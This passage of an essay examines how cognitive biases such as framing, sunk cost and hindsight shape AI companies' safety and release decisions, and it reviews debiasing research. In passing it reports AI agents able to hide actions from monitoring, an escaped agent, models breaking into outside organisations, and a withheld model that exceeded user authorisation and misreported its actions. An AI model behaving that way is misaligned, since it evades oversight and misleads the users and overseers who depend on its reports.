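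We could learn more from how a company treats a weakness that has harmed nobody and made no headlines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a possible example. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If OpenAI responded less strongly to this discovery than to an equally dangerous incident that became public, availability bias or public pressure would be a likely reason. Telling those two apart would also require an incident that staff remembered vividly but outsiders never heard about.

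### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks, but it more often exceeded what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The news came just before the company's conference for software developers, where it has often presented new products.

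A simple sunk-cost account predicts that OpenAI would have released the model, since it had already paid to develop it and had set a date. The decision to withhold it is only weak evidence against that account, because OpenAI did not abandon what it had paid for. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the company expects to use the same base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* likewise reports that OpenAI will continue refining the underlying model. Managers could therefore regard the money as an investment in the next release rather than a loss.

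A more careful sunk-cost account would predict that OpenAI will keep repairing the base for too long. Suppose that repairing it costs $60 million and training an equally good replacement costs $50 million. A company that chooses the repair because it has already spent $200 million on the base is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. If the repair costs only $20 million, keeping the base saves money. Outsiders don't know the repair or replacement cost for GPT-6.1 Astra.

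Incentives could also explain why OpenAI held the model back. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so delaying a successor meant losing less revenue than if it had nothing to sell. A model that gives users false accounts of its own actions might lose customers, and releasing one under so much scrutiny could have made regulation more likely. If incentives explain the decision, OpenAI should be stricter when it has a good product on sale and more lenient when a rival is taking its customers. Holding back a model that failed the same tests while a rival was taking its customers would weaken this explanation.

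Jain described the decision as a "trade-off", and the test results show what was being traded. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. A model that persists through obstacles is more useful but also more likely to go further than the user wanted. People who disagree about how persistent a model should be may simply give different weight to usefulness and to staying within what the user wanted.

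The decision was also separate from the September pause in training. OpenAI said the escaped agent ran on a different model, and InfoCity reports that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. But the two events came within days of each other, so the escape may have made everyone involved more cautious.

### "Pace", "brakes" and "stifle"

News outlets described this one decision differently in their headlines. Rai wrote that OpenAI "shelves" the release, Mint used "pauses", and Digital Trends used "pulls the plug". A reader could expect a paused release to happen eventually, but not one that the company has pulled the plug on.

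The wider debate about slowing AI development used similar language. In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry should "pace the frontier". President Donald Trump said that the United States would not put on the "brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. "Pace" suggests a runner who keeps moving forward at a speed chosen to last. Brakes reduce a vehicle's existing speed, so the word makes the current speed the reference point and any slowdown a loss. "Stifle" means suffocate, which draws attention to the benefits that people would lose.

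All three are emphasis frames, and they may refer to different policies. A person could consistently support "pacing", meaning outside inspection of AI companies, and oppose "braking", meaning a complete halt. If public support for a slowdown varied with the word in the question, some of the variation would come from people imagining different measures, and that part would not be evidence of bias. The choice of words is also not evidence of a speaker's motives, since someone who sincerely thinks a policy is harmful will describe it that way.

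OpenAI's August pause comes closer to a fair comparison, because two descriptions cover the same events. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", while Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) uses a braking metaphor in its headline. But company announcements and trade magazines have different readers, so comparing those readers' opinions would not isolate the effect of the words. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about the two-week pause and randomly vary only the metaphor. The effect on support could be small, because "pace" and "brakes" describe a policy, and rewording policies made no difference to support in experiments by Sahn and colleagues.

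### What outsiders can't see

Anyone who studies these decisions already knows how they turned out, so hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, can affect their judgment. Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a real legal case, in which a city had decided not to hire somebody to watch a drawbridge. Participants had to call the city negligent if the chance of a flood had been more than 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. Telling another group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference, and 56% of them still called the city negligent.

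OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the July break-in that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Yudkowsky points out that engineers had seen warning signs of the fault that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle in 1986, but to prevent the disaster without hindsight, they would have had to attend to every warning that looked equally serious. Similarly, to judge OpenAI's staff fairly, one would need to know how many similar signals they received that led to nothing. Ignoring the early signals looks careless if there were three of these false alarms, but may have been unavoidable if there were 3,000.

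Companies also choose much of what the public learns, and when. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have overestimated the length of the pause. Security may be a good reason for such a delay, but the delay still affects the public evidence about companies' decisions.

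Selective disclosure can make a company look more careful than it is. A developer might receive 20 serious warnings in a year, pause after four of them and carry on after the other 16. If it announces only the pauses, and one of the decisions to carry on leads to a public accident, outsiders will know of five warnings and see that the company paused after 80% of them, when the true figure is 20%. Leaks can make a company look less careful than it is, because former employees are more likely to talk to journalists about a broken promise than a kept one.

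Even complete records would not be enough to show whether the July break-in caused OpenAI's pause through the availability heuristic. The ideal comparison would be the same company at the same time, with the same information about its models but without the break-in. The nearest real comparison is Anthropic, whose models also broke into outside organisations in 2026. But Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its products, finances and safety policy, any of which could explain a difference in how the two companies responded. Both also faced the same public alarm that year, which could explain any similarity.

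## Trials of methods for reducing bias

Researchers can test ways of reducing bias by changing how a choice is described, or how people prepare for it, and seeing whether people then choose differently. The evidence is best for changes to descriptions, because researchers have tested these directly on framing effects. Most trials of training and AI advice have targeted other biases. The procedures that AI developers themselves use, such as safety thresholds fixed in advance, have the least evidence.

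### Complete descriptions

Framing has the most effect on readers who see only one side of an outcome, so one remedy is to state the good and bad results of every option together. In DeKay's experiment, this cut the framing effect by more than half. Readers need no training that they might later forget, but the benefit lasts only as long as people keep writing complete reports. DeKay's participants had nothing at stake, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on staff at an AI company.

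The developer with the $30 million test shows what a complete report would look like. Two managers might summarise the decision like this:

- "Releasing now saves $30 million and has a 96% chance of causing no damage. Testing would only raise that to 99.5%."
- "Releasing now carries a 4% chance of $1 billion of damage. For $30 million, testing would remove seven-eighths of that risk."

Both summaries are accurate, and each makes a different decision look obvious. A table of absolute numbers gives both sides:

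| In 1,000 releases like this one | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that cause no damage | 960 | 995 |
| Releases that cause $1 billion of damage | 40 | 5 |
| Total damage | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| Total cost of testing | nothing | $30 billion |

The table shows that testing prevents 35 disasters and that 965 of the 1,000 tests make no difference. If the developer knows only that the risk without testing lies between 1% and 8%, the table should show "10 to 80" disasters instead of 40. Even after reading the table carefully, a company that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage could still release without testing.

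The table also makes the reader consider many releases at once. Combining decisions eliminated the error in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with pairs of gambles, but in that experiment one pair was better than the other whatever happened. Safety decisions rarely include an option like that, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Warnings look less promising. In the drawbridge experiment that Yudkowsky describes, telling people to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which job seekers received the same recommendation as direct advice, with a reference to what similar job seekers do, or with a warning about biases that can affect a job search. The effects were broadly similar, and there was no systematic sign that the warning worked better than direct advice. This experiment measured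 responses to the recommendation, not bias, so it is only indirect evidence. But unlike a complete description, a warning about framing leaves the reader to work out what is missing.

### Training

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested a short course with professional risk analysts. They recruited 71 analysts who had contributed to one European country's national risk assessment, which covers dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. They estimated that these were 50% to 60% of all such analysts in the country, which they agreed not to name. They also recruited 118 master's students in related subjects.

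The course, which took about 40 minutes, targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. After a 15-minute lecture on biases, participants worked through a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before and after the course, they answered questions about how to test a rule or find the cause of an event. Each person's score was the share of answers in which they looked for confirming evidence when they should have looked for evidence that could prove the idea wrong.

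Bias scores fell by a similar amount in both groups after the course. The reported test implies a drop of about 0.35 times the standard deviation of individual changes. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, even on questions unrelated to national risks, which the researchers had not expected. But the analysts were still far from unbiased, with an average score that never fell below 35%, compared with a low of at least 45% for the students.

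The main weakness of the trial is that everyone took the course, so people may have done better the second time partly because they had practised. The researchers gave half of each group the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement. The trial didn't measure how long the benefit lasts, because people were retested in the same session.

Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a video or a computer game reduced several biases for at least two months. In 2019 Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge compared graduate students who happened to take such training before an unannounced business case with others who took it afterwards. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the worse, hypothesis-confirming solution. Nothing in the case reminded the students of the training, so this is better evidence that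 its effects transfer to other decisions. But the case was still coursework, and it was based on the Challenger launch.

Almost half of the analysts and a tenth of the students said they already knew about cognitive biases, but this knowledge did not predict their scores before the course. Both groups also thought they were less biased than the average person, and those beliefs were unrelated to their scores. A company therefore could not identify who needs training by asking its staff.

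The course might suit people who evaluate AI models for safety. An evaluator who believes a model is safe can run many ordinary requests and watch it refuse the harmful ones, or look for an unusual harmful request that it fails to refuse. Training against confirmation bias encourages the second approach. This doesn't show that training reduces framing effects, because someone who is good at looking for contrary evidence can still prefer a filter that "blocks 95%" to one that "misses 5%".

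### Advice from an AI model

A manager could also ask an AI model for a second opinion. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a British government unit, tested the effect of such advice on 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no chatbot, a second could consult one if they wished, and a third had to consult one before answering. The fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to make them reflect and did not give answers.

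Compulsory advice reduced three of the biases tested:

| | No chatbot | Compulsory advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra people who kept a hotel meeting room after paying $300 rather than a $30 deposit | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: extra people who switched to a worse taxi route after one late arrival on the better route | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: change in the median estimate of daily births in the US when a random number was 50,000 rather than 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |

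Two of these tests have ambiguous results. In the sunk-cost test, people who had paid only the deposit still owed $270 for the hotel room, while those who had paid $300 owed nothing. Anyone with a slight preference for the hotel could sensibly keep it if it was fully paid for but give it up if they still owed $270, so not all of the 29 points reflect sunk-cost bias. In the anchoring test, the chatbot could tell people roughly how many births there are, which would give them a fact they lacked without necessarily improving their judgement.

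Chatbot advice made another bias, the decoy effect, worse. BIT offered people a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print, and sometimes added a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one. The decoy drew about 10% of people away from the cheap subscription when they had no chatbot, but about 30% when they had to use one. The chatbot correctly identified the decoy as a trick to sell the expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription anyway because it was clearly better than the decoy.

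The reflective version did not reliably reduce any of the three biases in the table. The advice also had no lasting effect. When BIT later took the chatbot away and gave everyone new problems about decoys and sunk costs, the groups did equally well. A company that wants the benefit would have to use the chatbot for every decision.

All these results are uncertain because many people dropped out. Without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult one. This suggests that about a quarter of the people who finished without the chatbot would have given up if they had had to use it. If those people were unusually biased, the chatbot would appear to help even if it did nothing. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, some of the chatbot's effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

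BIT did not test gain and loss wording. Its trial also raises a problem with using a chatbot to counter framing, because the chatbot received the same text as the participant, including the detail designed to mislead. A manager who pastes a one-sided memo into a chatbot for advice likewise gives it only one side of the case.

### Framing effects in the models

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on scenarios he wrote himself, so that the scenarios could not have been in the models' training data. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option in four of the scenarios.

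| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The championship and maritime results fit prospect theory, the merger result shows almost no effect, and the career result is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Payne concludes that the context of a decision affects a model's choice more than whether the model faces a gain or a loss.

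Payne's scenarios do not isolate the effect of wording, though. In the gain version of the championship problem, the game is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A human coach would be right to gamble in the second game but not the first. Payne also found that framing effects disappeared when he gave two of the models the problems in mathematical notation. The models' explanations suggest that these problems specified that every point had equal value, which would make indifference the only correct answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from removing the language.

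Payne found no consistent difference between models that reason step by step and those that do not. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes more encouraging results from a newer comparison of 20 models, in which wording influenced the choices of conversational models but not of reasoning models. It also describes a study of models' advice, which is closer to a second opinion. Stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed seven models' recommendations in about a third of the matched sets of high-stakes prompts. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals.

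A model's final choices can hide its sensitivity to framing. Jev is a model that chooses between fixed options and returns a probability for each, so that other software can act on the result. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the disease problem 1,000 times. Jev chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. But loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by about 34 percentage points. By the paper's formula for confidence, the probability of the sure option fell from about 95% to about 60%.

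This would matter if a company let software act on any answer with a probability above 80% and sent the rest to a person, because the software would act alone under one wording but not the other. The company couldn't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount, because in an edited version of the problem, loss wording *lowered* the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. The order of the answers also affected some of Jev's choices. When one programme eliminated a risk completely and another prevented more harm overall, Jev chose the more effective programme 99.6% of the time if it was listed second, but only 65.6% if it was listed first.

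Models seem less loss averse than people. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), nine models chose between sure amounts and gambles worth up to £12. Their estimated loss-aversion multipliers ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Most of the models usually picked the option with the higher expected value.

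The lack of loss aversion does not make the models immune to framing, because loss aversion does not affect a choice in which every outcome is a loss. The stakes were also tiny. A model that gives equal weight to a £12 loss and a £12 gain may treat a company's bankruptcy quite differently. If it treats bankruptcy the same way, its advice could be too bold for a board with good reason to fear ruin.

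Marks and Vollberg also asked models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When two of the models rated outcomes one at a time, they gave strong ratings even to small amounts. When they rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money. This resembles the benefit people get from judging several decisions at once. In the models, however, the benefit appeared in ratings, which did not reliably explain their choices.

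Instructions do little to reduce bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now well out of date. Adding one sentence that told a model to think of itself as a rational investor increased rational answers by about 4% on questions about preferences and 3% on questions about beliefs. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help with the problems based on prospect theory. A summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers by about 29%. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may also have prompted the usual human answers.

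Showing a model both descriptions looks more promising. *DeFrame* (2026) found that after general instructions to avoid bias, models' answers to positively and negatively worded prompts often still differed greatly. Giving the model the alternative wording and asking it to reconsider made its answers more consistent. The tests concerned fairness and harmful answers, not risky choices, but the method is close to the one that worked best for people.

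An adviser can also introduce its own frame. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), the share of people who chose a particular college rose from 53% to 70% when a chatbot presented that college as the status quo. The same framing had no clear effect on a choice between investments.

A company that wants a model's second opinion on a release should ask for it at least twice, in separate conversations, with the wording and the order of the options reversed. If the answers disagree, the presentation has influenced the advice, and the company should not rely on either answer. Agreement is less informative because a model can be consistently wrong. Jev answered a well-known probability puzzle correctly all 500 times, then got an edited version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

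### Company procedures

A procedure can influence a decision even if nobody notices a bias. Five such procedures are common suggestions for risky projects, but researchers have tested only two of them in ways that bear on whether they reduce bias.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and everyone writes down why. Before releasing a model, for example, staff might imagine that criminals used it to attack a hospital, and then explain how the criminals got past the safeguards. The exercise lets people express doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins reported that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. Lowering confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but the result does not show that premortems lead to better decisions. A premortem could also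 make a team too cautious about a sound plan.

A team can base a forecast on its record with similar past projects instead of on its own expectations. Suppose a team expects a safety evaluation to take four weeks, but its last eight evaluations took between six and 14 weeks, with a median of nine. The forecast should start at nine weeks and move only if the team has a specific reason to expect this evaluation to differ. Chang and colleagues (2016) tested less than an hour of training that included this technique, in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. The training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with no training, but it covered several techniques, so the comparison with past cases may account for only part of the gain. The technique also requires past cases, and a developer has a record of late evaluations but none of catastrophes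 from models like the one it is about to release.

The case for the other three procedures rests on argument. Nobody appears to have run a trial that compares AI release decisions with and without them.

**Thresholds fixed in advance** commit a company to a response before it knows the test results. For example, it might promise to hold back any model that completes a certain kind of cyberattack in more than 5% of attempts. Prospect theory suggests this should help, because a delay feels like a loss once a launch date exists, and a company that sets its threshold a year earlier doesn't have a launch date yet. It also doesn't know yet which threshold would let it release the model.

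**A safety case** is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It changes the default, so that a model stays unreleased unless somebody can justify releasing it. This could have a large effect, since members of parliament tended to favour whichever plan they were told was the status quo. But someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe is likely to look for confirming evidence. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Having a separate team look for faults in the argument might reduce this problem.

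**Outside evaluators** have no launch date of their own to meet. Heerma van Voss and colleagues note that people detect bias less readily in their own judgements than in other people's, which is another reason to ask an outsider. However, evaluators who depend on the developer for payment or access have their own incentives, and those who see only the developer's summary get its framing too. Evaluators would do better to get the raw results and write their own description before reading the developer's.

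One objection to thresholds is that the company that sets them can change them, as Anthropic did with its conditions for a pause. If a company can move a threshold whenever it becomes expensive, the threshold offers little protection when it is needed.

This is a good objection to thresholds that a company can change at once and in private. Thresholds may still need to change if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing or a new safeguard makes an old limit pointless. A company could allow for this while making it harder to change thresholds for convenience. For example, changes could apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, so that nobody could relax a limit to get a finished model released. The company could also be required to publish its reasons and get an outside body to agree.

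If a company sets a threshold and later abandons it, outsiders can still compare the old limit with the new one and ask whether the company changed it because it had learned more about the risk or only in response to its rivals. Without the original limit, they wouldn't know that anything had changed. But no company will keep to its own rule for long if breaking it is profitable enough.

### Using loss wording on purpose

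Someone who thinks companies spend too little on safety might use framing effects instead of reducing them. For example, a safety team could describe every decision in terms of possible losses, hoping that managers will spend more to prevent them.

Some research on health messages supports a version of this idea. *CogBias* (2026) summarises a 1997 article by Rothman and Salovey as showing that gain wording encourages people to prevent illness and loss wording encourages them to get checked for it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is like a check-up, and adding a filter is like prevention, so loss wording should promote tests but not filters. The effect is unlikely to be large, because later meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen found only very small differences between the two kinds of message.

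A better argument for emphasising losses is that some losses do matter more. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows mathematically that a decision maker who only maximises expected reward can behave as though it were loss averse if some failures are irreversible. Suppose a company expects to make ten more releases worth $10 million each. A failure that costs $20 million and bankrupts the company also costs it the $100 million from those releases, so the total loss is $120 million, six times the immediate loss. An observer who counted only the $20 million would think the company was irrationally afraid of losses, and a memo that drew attention to the other $100 million would correct that mistake.

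That argument supports telling managers about consequences they have overlooked, but not choosing a wording because it makes the *same* consequences feel worse. Such loss wording works equally well for trivial and serious risks, so it could move money from an important test to an unimportant one. Anyone can use it, so a sales director could describe the same delay as a loss of customers, and managers would then be choosing between two exaggerations.

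Nobody has measured the size of any bias managers have against safety, or how much loss wording offsets it, so a safety team can't know whether its wording would restore the balance. Loss wording might even add to the bias, since the 1992 formulas predict that it can lower the most a manager would pay for protection. Defenders of deliberate framing can reply that every memo needs some wording, and that managers already lean against safety because the accidents it prevents are invisible, but they would still need those measurements to choose wording that corrects the bias.

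A board that discovers its safety team has been choosing words to influence it also has good reason to trust the team less and to discount its next warning, which may be the one that matters. The team can test its wording by asking whether it would still work if the board knew why the team had chosen it. The reminder about bankruptcy passes, because the board would still want to know about the other $100 million. "Misses 5%" fails if the team left out "blocks 95%" because it sounded too reassuring.

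Loss wording is easier to justify in public warnings, because a sign or an alert has to get people's attention and is often too short to show both sides. Telling users that "turning this safeguard off will expose your files" is fair if it is true and the risk is serious. A board deciding on a $30 million test has time to read a four-row table, so the safety team should show it both sides.
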